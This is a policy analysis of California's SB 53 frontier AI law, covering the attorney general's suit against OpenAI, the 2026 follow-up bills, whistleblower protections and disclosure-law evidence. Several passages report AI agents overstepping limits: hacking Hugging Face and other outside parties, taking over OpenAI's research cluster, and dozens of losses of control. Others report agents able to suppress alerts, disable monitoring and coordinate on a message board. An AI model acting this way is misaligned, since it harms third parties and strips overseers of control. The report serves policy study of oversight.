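The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. SB 53 is not mentioned in the caption, in the complaint's opening paragraphs, or in the Xinhua, Associated Press, CalMatters and CyberScoop reports on the suit. Bonta seeks the $2,500 per violation that the Unfair Competition Law allows, not the much larger penalties available under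 SB 53.

Bonta could still use SB 53 without suing under it. The "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of almost any other statute as unfair competition, so he could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 and that this was an unlawful business practice. Some of his allegations resemble SB 53 violations. A company that fails to follow its own policies may be breaching its safety framework, if the policies are part of it, and a company that misrepresents its safeguards may be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

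If the "unlawful" claim rests partly on SB 53, the case could produce the first ruling on what a safety framework legally requires a company to do, and other developers would have to reread their own frameworks in light of it. If SB 53 plays no part, the state's most important action so far against a frontier developer relies entirely on laws that long predate 2026. Bonta could have brought the same case if Newsom had vetoed SB 53, so any caution it prompts at other companies would not be an effect of SB 53.

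Bonta's choice of the older laws does not imply that he thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53. SB 53 bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its framework, so OpenAI could argue that a claim about isolated test environments concerns ordinary security. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limit. It also lets a judge order a company to change its practices, which is what Bonta mainly wants, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine.

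The fines themselves could be small. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, however, and that would produce a far larger number for a company with OpenAI's audience. Bonta is also asking for restitution and for any profits derived from the alleged violations.

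California Attorney General Rob Bonta has additional leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its competitors. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. The speed of the OpenAI case may therefore not indicate how quickly the state would act against another developer.

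Private groups have also used the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which lists Irreplaceable Education Fund as the first plaintiff, seeks court orders rather than money. The groups could not have sued for penalties under SB 53.

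### Using a framework to prove deception

SB 53 could help with cases under other laws, because it requires companies to put safety claims in writing. Suppose a company states in its framework that it tests dangerous models only in isolated environments with constant monitoring, but investigators find that staff left a test running unmonitored over a weekend. The state could use the framework and the monitoring records to argue that the company had misled the public, whether or not the lapse also violated SB 53.

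The state would have an easier task in one respect under the Unfair Competition Law. It would have to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular person relied on the statement. That law has no direct counterpart to SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Before SB 53 became law, Bonta's office had warned AI developers in its *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing California Laws to Artificial Intelligence* that consumer protection law applied to them.

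A deception claim based on a company's safety framework works only if the framework contains specific statements. Courts generally do not treat vague boasts as deceptive, so a precise promise about monitoring would be much better evidence than a promise to take safety seriously. This gives companies a second legal reason to write vaguely, in addition to SB 53's own penalties. Redactions could also weaken a case, because it is hard to argue that a passage misled the public if the public could not read it.

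How much SB 53 adds to a case also depends on the company. OpenAI had a public framework and had made many other public assurances about safety well before the law required any, so Bonta could have quoted those without the law. SB 53 would add more in a case against a developer that would otherwise have published nothing.

### Who can check compliance

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's remark in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 applies to some duties more than others.

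| Duty of large frontier developers | Who can check it | What the public knows as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anyone | The leading American developers have published one |
| Follow the framework | Company insiders; the attorney general, if he can obtain internal records | One prominent allegation, over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no official finding |
| Send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Cal OES, which sees only what the company sends | No count and no contents |
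| Report critical safety incidents | Cal OES, if the company or someone else tells it | No count; Cal OES said the Hugging Face breach did not qualify |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The attorney general, by comparing statements with internal records | Allegations of misleading safety claims against OpenAI, in a suit filed under other laws |

Following the framework is the duty most likely to affect risk, but outsiders can rarely check whether a developer does so. Unlike Illinois, California does not require a yearly audit, so its attorney general must suspect a problem before looking for records.

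Getting information from a company can be slow even with a subpoena. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has cooperated. If Bonta's account is right, California could not get a full list of what had gone wrong, even with a formal investigation and a well-known incident to ask about. It would presumably learn less from a company it had no reason to suspect.

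The state has been trying to build expertise. In November 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the new AI laws (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). His office was still monitoring developers' compliance with SB 53 in December 2026 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Such monitoring might catch a missing framework or an overdue report on a new model, but is much less likely to catch a skipped test.

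### OpenAI asks for stronger rules

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On August 21, 2026, a month after admitting its role in the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law. It was the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web.

The company wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

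That definition covers the Hugging Face breach and probably the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which involved no third party. A rule that covers only harm to outsiders would miss some of the earliest warnings, which tend to appear inside the company. Still, OpenAI was asking for a duty to monitor for incidents, and SB 53 does not impose one so directly.

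OpenAI's motives for requesting more regulation were probably mixed. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a seller of AI control systems, thought the safeguards might be necessary but said the added expense could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. By August 2026 it was already paying for the kind of safeguards it wanted the law to require, and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It would therefore gain if its rivals had to pay for them too.

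OpenAI's request is evidence of a gap in SB 53, whatever the motive. The company with the most detailed knowledge of the breach concluded that the law did not cover the stage of development at which it happened. Calvin welcomed the request for this reason, writing that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

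### The bills of December 2026

On December 7, legislators introduced two bills that would go much further than OpenAI had asked. Bonta is sponsoring both. Neither has had a vote, and the new session's main work doesn't start until January 2027.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on both bills, summarizes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". Independent safety auditors would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). The bill would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model tenfold, to 10^25 operations. It would also count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, it includes provisions on emergency shutdown.

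The evaluators would address the verification gap more directly than Illinois's audit does. An annual auditor mostly sees the records the company has kept. An evaluator working at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in late May, when the company's own incident leaders had not. But evaluators could also become reluctant to embarrass the people they work with every day, and their warnings would need to reach an official with the power and the will to act.

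Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of AI development. Developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing resources between safety research and making AI more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. According to White, Cal OES could limit the deployment of frontier models and require companies to do more research into the models' risks. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would cap the share of computing power spent on AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research.

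| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed | SB 27, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | None required | Evaluators embedded in the companies | Independent evaluators check monthly reports |
| Main addition to the state's control over developers | Penalties for violating disclosure duties or the company's own framework | Stronger enforcement and provisions on emergency shutdown | Power to limit deployment; limits on computing power for AI research |
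| Treatment of AI that improves itself | No specific category of catastrophic risk | Counts as a catastrophic risk | Limits the computing resources companies can devote to it |

Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but writes that a year earlier he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation of a bill like SB 27. That danger remains, because a cap on one kind of computing could push companies to relabel their work, and officials would have to decide which experiments count as safety research when many also serve other purposes. Legislators may also cut the bills heavily, as they did with SB 53 in 2025.

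### Where the evidence for the bills came from

Supporters of SB 53 expected the law to produce evidence for better laws. Follow-up legislation came within fifteen months of its signing, but that suggests success by this standard only if the evidence behind it came from SB 53.

Most of the visible evidence, including what is known about the Hugging Face breach, came from company announcements and journalists. Boone reported that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Becker, explaining SB 27, cited recent advances in AI and conversations in which companies said they were "terrified" of the risks.

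OpenAI gave Bonta's investigators the figure of more than 80 losses of control. If only 27 cases were public, voluntary disclosure had left out about two-thirds of the total. No published SB 53 report revealed that total either. White reports that Bonta justified further legislation partly by citing the risks that lawmakers and regulators were identifying through enforcement.

SB 53's reports are also less likely to have played a large role because both bills came before Cal OES's first incident summary and the Department of Technology's first yearly advice were due.

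Confidential reports could have influenced the two bills without the public knowing. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the governor and the Legislature, and Mowshowitz says the bills implement recommendations from a recent report by Newsom's administration. The officials involved could have seen filings that the public has not. Nobody has publicly identified a provision in either bill that came from a confidential report.

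SB 53 did contribute in a less intended way. Because the law already defined a reportable incident, Cal OES had to decide whether the Hugging Face breach met that definition, and its answer gave legislators a concrete example of what they had left out. Bauer-Kahan could also amend a statute that already had definitions and a reporting office. If the January summary describes a serious incident that was not already public, it will be the first public sign that the reporting duty is producing new evidence.

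## What is known about whistleblower protection

California's attorney general depends on employees to tell him when a company breaks its own safety framework. According to the National Law Review, SB 53's ban on retaliation is the only part of the law that employees can enforce themselves.

### What SB 53 added to the general law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected any employee who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of law. SB 53 did not amend that section but expanded what it covers, because any employee can now report a breach of SB 53's new duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, calls this increase in reportable issues SB 53's major success on whistleblowing.

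SB 53's own protection covers a smaller group, the "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. But they may report a danger from a catastrophic risk even when the company is not breaking any law.

Suppose an engineer who builds a chatbot's payment system learns that her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The general whistleblower law protects her if she reports it. If she instead learns that the company is lawfully running a model that could help someone release a pathogen, neither the general law nor SB 53 clearly protects her. A colleague on the biosecurity team could report the same danger under SB 53.

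| | General law (section 1102.5) | SB 53's own protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Violations of law, now including violations of SB 53 | Violations of SB 53, and dangers from catastrophic risk that may be lawful |
| Where they can report it | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague able to investigate or fix the problem | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague able to investigate or fix the problem |
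| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required at large frontier developers |
| Contractors | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 does not list Cal OES among the recipients of protected disclosures, although Cal OES receives the companies' incident reports. California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a violation to Cal OES, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Neither law explicitly protects someone who goes to the press, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" in SB 53 includes members of Congress.

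The remedies available to employees are stronger than the fines. A court can issue a temporary order against the company, and must consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* faults the law for lacking proper remedies, but LawAI notes that those in the existing Labor Code apply. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for a large developer that files an incident report late, so a company is more likely to worry about damages and publicity than about the fine.

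### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. This could matter more than the right to go to the attorney general, because someone inside the company can stop a test the same day. Officers and directors receive the complaints, except those that accuse them personally.

An employee may use the reporting channel if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for the belief. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly, have their identity leak, and have no claim under SB 53. LawAI adds that the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify the person. Identifying them might not be hard if only a dozen people knew about the model behavior they reported.

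The law also requires only a "reasonable" process and doesn't say who should run it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels once ran through its legal team, and describes this as a major conflict of interest because the same team would defend the company.

External reports may offer somewhat more privacy. Covered employees may use the attorney general's hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. LawAI's criticism that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore too strong in the hotline's case.

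### Who falls outside

Nobody yet knows how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. The whistleblower section counts the theft of model weights that damages property as a critical safety incident, so LawAI suggests that anyone working on information security might qualify. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members who handle catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, and until then some employees won't know whether they are protected. Companies must notify covered employees of their rights, so the list of recipients would show how each company interprets the definition of a covered employee.

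Neither law covers contractors, although companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. A full-time contractor on a long engagement could argue in court that they are really an employee. Outside evaluators are in a worse position. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from warning a regulator, or even the company's own board, about a catastrophic risk.

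The protection may also have applied to very few companies at first. In late January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic had published its compliance framework by then, so it evidently expected SB 53 to apply to it.

### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, legislators limited the protection to employees whose job duties include addressing risks from AI. Two groups that had supported earlier drafts, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, criticized the change. Governor Newsom's working group had recommended covering contractors, and SB 1047 would have covered them.

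Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise, saying that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that the sponsors took companies' concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity seriously. That is a reasonable argument against protecting leaks to the press, but a weaker one against protecting contractors who go to the attorney general, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law and legislators could have exempted contractors' reports too.

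The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed even the narrower version, arguing that existing law already covered AI and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. Existing law covered reports of illegal conduct but not reports of lawful dangers, and covering those was SB 53's main addition.

Senator Wiener called that addition "a very bold new step". The Public Press replied that federal aviation, motor vehicle and rail laws have long protected workers who report hazards, whether or not anyone broke the law. New York's general whistleblower law also protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. LawAI notes that the New York law covers significant harm to even one person, which is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

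Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a foreseeable risk before any harm occurs, and any employee may report a broken framework commitment that has hurt nobody. The Public Press also claims that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, but this seems to be a misreading. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but the definition of that term determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report.

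Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe it. Her complaint still has some force, because an employee who thinks a model might kill between five and 500 people must decide whether the law protects them, and may keep quiet.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower bar by protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger even if the danger is not catastrophic (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar amendment to the annual defense bill that would also cover contractors.

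### What AI company staff did in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave, and that he told her companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

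Neither man is publicly known to have invoked SB 53, and it would have offered little protection for what they did because it does not cover public posts. Coxon had already quit, so Anthropic could no longer fire him. He may also have made a confidential report, but nobody has said so.

By July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not demand an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees who sign a letter alongside their own bosses take little risk, so the letter is not a test of whistleblower protection.

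Staff also spoke out before SB 53 existed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Staff in 2026 may have spoken more freely because the dangers seemed closer or because so many colleagues agreed with them, so crediting the law would require evidence that it affected someone's decision.

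SB 53 might now partly help someone in Kokotajlo's position. It bars developers from signing contracts that stop a covered employee from taking a protected concern to the attorney general. But a developer could apparently still make an employee's equity depend on not criticizing the company in public.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if her account is right, SB 53 might not have applied, because child-safety concerns would not usually meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

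The Hugging Face breach would have been a better occasion for a whistleblower report under SB 53. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May. If that access violated the company's own framework, any employee who reasonably believed so could have told the attorney general. No public account mentions such a report.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

Researchers know much more about whistleblowers in corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large U.S. companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent of detections, auditors for 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for 7 percent.

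Financial rewards seemed to make a large difference. Anyone who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can receive a share of the money recovered, and these suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds but only 14 percent of those in other industries. Health care companies differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Employees also have reason to hesitate. In 82 percent of the study's cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

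Whistleblowing also seems to change how companies behave. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) used federal records of employees' complaints to compare the companies they named with companies that had no complaints. After the complaints, the named companies misreported their finances less and became less aggressive in avoiding tax, relative to the others, for at least two years. But employees may complain when misconduct is at its worst, and some of those companies might have improved anyway. The study also measured the effect of complaints, not of a law protecting the people who make them.

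The best estimate of a whole program's effect comes from research on the SEC's whistleblower awards, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. The program's effect is hard to isolate because it applied to every listed company at once. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) used a comparison group of companies that were already exposed to similar state laws because state pension funds held their shares. Accounting fraud fell by about 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to that group. This effect is substantial, but the program offers large payments as well as protection.

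Some evidence also supports internal reporting channels. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed records from a company that runs reporting hotlines for U.S. firms. Firms with heavier hotline use later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The hotlines were not necessarily the cause, since well-run firms may attract more reports. Still, many internal reports do not necessarily mean that a company has many problems.

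### How far the evidence carries over to AI

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no award, and copying the SEC's formula would not fix that. The SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, which is the most a company can owe for a single violation of SB 53. Even an award of 30 percent of that maximum would be $300,000, or about 15 percent of the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. An AI employee might still qualify for an SEC award if a company misled investors about safety. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm note, describes lower awards and reduced SEC enforcement, though it says regulators still prioritize AI.

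Bookkeepers, suppliers and investors may all notice an accounting fraud, but only a small team may know how an unreleased AI model behaved in a test. Each potential whistleblower is therefore more valuable, and easier for the company to identify.

Fraud is also illegal, so a regulator who receives a good tip can act on it, but an AI danger may not break any law. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, so an employee could risk their career to give an accurate warning that the attorney general may be unable to act on.

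Staff seem to doubt that the government would respond well to a warning. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. But the result suggests that employees want more than protection from retaliation.

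For these reasons, the 12 to 22 percent estimate for the SEC program is a poor guide to SB 53. The fraud studies support the more modest claim that insiders often know about misconduct before anyone else and that companies respond when insiders report it.

### What could be counted

Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of the covered employees' reports he has reviewed. These summaries will provide the first official figures. If they give only totals, readers won't be able to tell whether the reports concerned a missing document or a dangerous model.

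Employees' awareness of their rights would be easier to measure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University that asks staff at six frontier companies about reporting channels and barriers to speaking up. The initiative does not plan to compare the companies. If the survey also recorded whether respondents had duties related to risk and knew their rights, researchers could repeat it each year to see whether the notices SB 53 requires were raising awareness.

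Company policies from before SB 53 took effect are another baseline for judging the law. In 2025, five of six leading AI companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. The Information reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have since updated theirs. SB 53 may have contributed, but it does not require publication, and AIWI was campaigning for publication at the same time. Before the law took effect, four companies also told the Future of Life Institute, in its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, so SB 53 cannot be the only reason for such policies.

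Data on how often employees use the internal channels would be more informative. Large developers already collect employees' reports for their directors, so they could publish the number of reports per 100 covered employees and how long each took to resolve. A rise in reports could mean more danger or more trust in the channels. Researchers would need to know how many reports proved correct to tell which.

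Some retaliation claims appear in court records, but private settlements and arbitration can hide others. A count of zero claims could mean that companies behave well or that employees are too afraid to report. Surveys about fear of retaliation would help distinguish between these explanations.

The most useful number would be how many reports led to a fix, such as a delayed release, a repaired test environment or a corrected public statement. An outside auditor could check a sample of these reports and ask whether the company already knew about the problem. Even one confirmed case of an employee relying on SB 53 and a company then removing a serious hazard would be stronger evidence than any of the resignations or letters of 2026.

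## What disclosure and reporting laws did in other industries

Nobody has yet measured the effects of a state frontier AI law, but older disclosure laws have been in force for decades, and economists have studied several of them closely. Mines and drinking water seem to have become safer under these laws, while report cards on heart surgery seem to have left the sickest patients worse off. A study of restaurant grades in Los Angeles, among those that supporters of disclosure cite most, may have reported a health benefit that did not exist.

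### How a comparison group helps

Suppose a new law requires publicly traded companies to disclose injuries at their mines but exempts private companies. Before the law, the publicly traded companies' mines had 10 injuries a year per thousand workers and the private companies' mines had 8. Two years later, both had 7.

It would be a mistake to credit the law with the whole drop from 10 to 7, because injuries also fell at mines it did not cover. Perhaps all the mines bought better machinery. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the uncovered group from the change in the covered group:

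effect = (7 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3 − (−1) = −2

Injuries at the private mines fell from 8 to 7 per thousand workers. Without the law, injuries at the listed companies' mines would probably also have fallen by 1, from 10 to 9. They fell to 7 instead, so the estimated effect of the law is 2 fewer injuries per thousand workers, or 22 percent of the expected 9.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, though they can start at different levels. If the listed companies happened to be closing their most dangerous mines at the time, for example, researchers would wrongly credit the law with the improvement. Nobody can directly observe how the groups would have changed without the law, so researchers check whether they moved together in earlier years. They also run placebo tests, which look for an "effect" in places or years where there was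 no law. If they find one, something is wrong with the comparison.

### Mines and drinking water

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Congress responded partly with a financial law that required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. A federal website already published these records, usually within a day of an inspection, so the rule mainly brought them to the attention of investors.

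*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with 23,533 mines whose owners did not. At the mines subject to the rule, safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Productivity at the affected coal mines also fell, which raised labor costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue. This added cost suggests that companies changed how they worked.

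A 2006 mine safety law, which followed similar accidents but applied to every mine, did not open such a gap between large listed companies and small private ones. This suggests that the rule had an effect beyond any tendency of public anger after the disaster to frighten large listed companies more. Investors also reacted to the new reports. A company's share price fell by 0.41 percent on average when it had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines. Mutual funds cut their holdings too, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment.

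This study is the best answer to critics who say that SB 53 merely wrote existing practice into law, because it suggests that requiring disclosure can change conduct even when the information is already public. But the parallel is limited because mine records were harder to trace to a company. Before 2010, the federal database often listed a subsidiary, so an outsider would have struggled to work out which mines a company owned. AI companies' safety frameworks were already on their own websites.

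The evidence on drinking water is also encouraging. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report listing any violations of federal standards. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent.

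*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) repeated the Massachusetts analysis nationally, using matched groups of suppliers that faced different disclosure requirements. Health-related violations fell by about 33 percent, and the reduction lasted for at least the four years observed. The requirement to disclose mattered more than the method, so the national data support mailing less strongly than the Massachusetts data did.

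The reason the reports worked is unclear. Customers could hardly switch suppliers, because nearly every supplier is a local monopoly. Political pressure may have played a part, though suppliers responded about equally whatever their customers' income, race or political party. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned from having to measure and report their own performance, but they had no data on suppliers' internal processes to test this.

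Some of the improvement may not be real. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76 percent of health-related violations to the national database, and earlier research in Massachusetts found suppliers timing or repeating their water samples in ways that avoided violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for that nationally, but they ruled out one kind of gaming, in which suppliers kill more bacteria by adding more disinfectant and so create more by-products that may cause cancer. Violations for those by-products did not rise.

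### Naming the worst offenders

Regulators can also publicize only the worst performers. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, adopted a common rule of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) compared the effects of fines just above and just below the cutoff. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA announced the first fine to the press. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers could not easily arrange to stay below it. Other workplaces in the same industry and within five kilometers of a publicized offender went on to have 73 percent fewer violations than those near an offender just under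 the cutoff. They also had fewer serious accidents.

He calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. In the paper's 2017 draft, he put the number at at least 40, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Even if the number were 40, a press release would cost OSHA much less than the inspections needed to match its effect.

The effect appeared only where labor unions were strong, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper. Workers apparently used the news to demand safer conditions, and employers acted early to avoid a dispute. Customers can matter as well. Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized the manufacturer's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

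By this logic, a well-publicized penalty against one AI company could make its rivals more careful, but SB 53 has yet to produce one.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing restaurants letter grades, based on hygiene inspections, to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. It also reported that restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B, whereas diners had not responded to hygiene scores before the grades were introduced.

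The fall in illness was the most important result, because higher scores could have come from inspectors becoming more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business. It was also the most widely cited. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and someone cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the adoption debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

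Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found a problem with the comparison group. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California a few years before the grades were introduced, and illness fell across the region as the outbreak faded. After January 1998, admissions dropped by about 17 percent both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its restaurant grading. That left no difference to attribute to the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the neighboring counties as a placebo test, they found an apparent benefit there too, even though those counties had never introduced the grades.

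In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but agreed that the decline is not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, since restaurant chains operate across county lines, but the neighbors would have to have benefited about as much as Los Angeles itself, so the outbreak is the simpler explanation. Nobody in this exchange re-examined the other two results, which may well be right. The grades may therefore have produced better inspection scores without any proven effect on health.

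Daniel Ho, who knew how a celebrated finding about disclosure can fail to hold up, was later a senior advisor on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

### The general case against disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest attack on disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that such a law works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it well, and readers notice, understand and act on it. Most people do not read long documents about unfamiliar subjects, and each new disclosure competes with the others for their attention. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws because they cost the state little and offend few people, and these laws can then replace rules that might have worked. Ho and colleagues note that Ben-Shahar and Schneider called disclosure a "spectacular failure", although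 they once treated the Los Angeles grades as a model of simplicity.

This argument applies well to AI safety frameworks. They are long and technical, and few of the people a catastrophe would hurt will ever read one.

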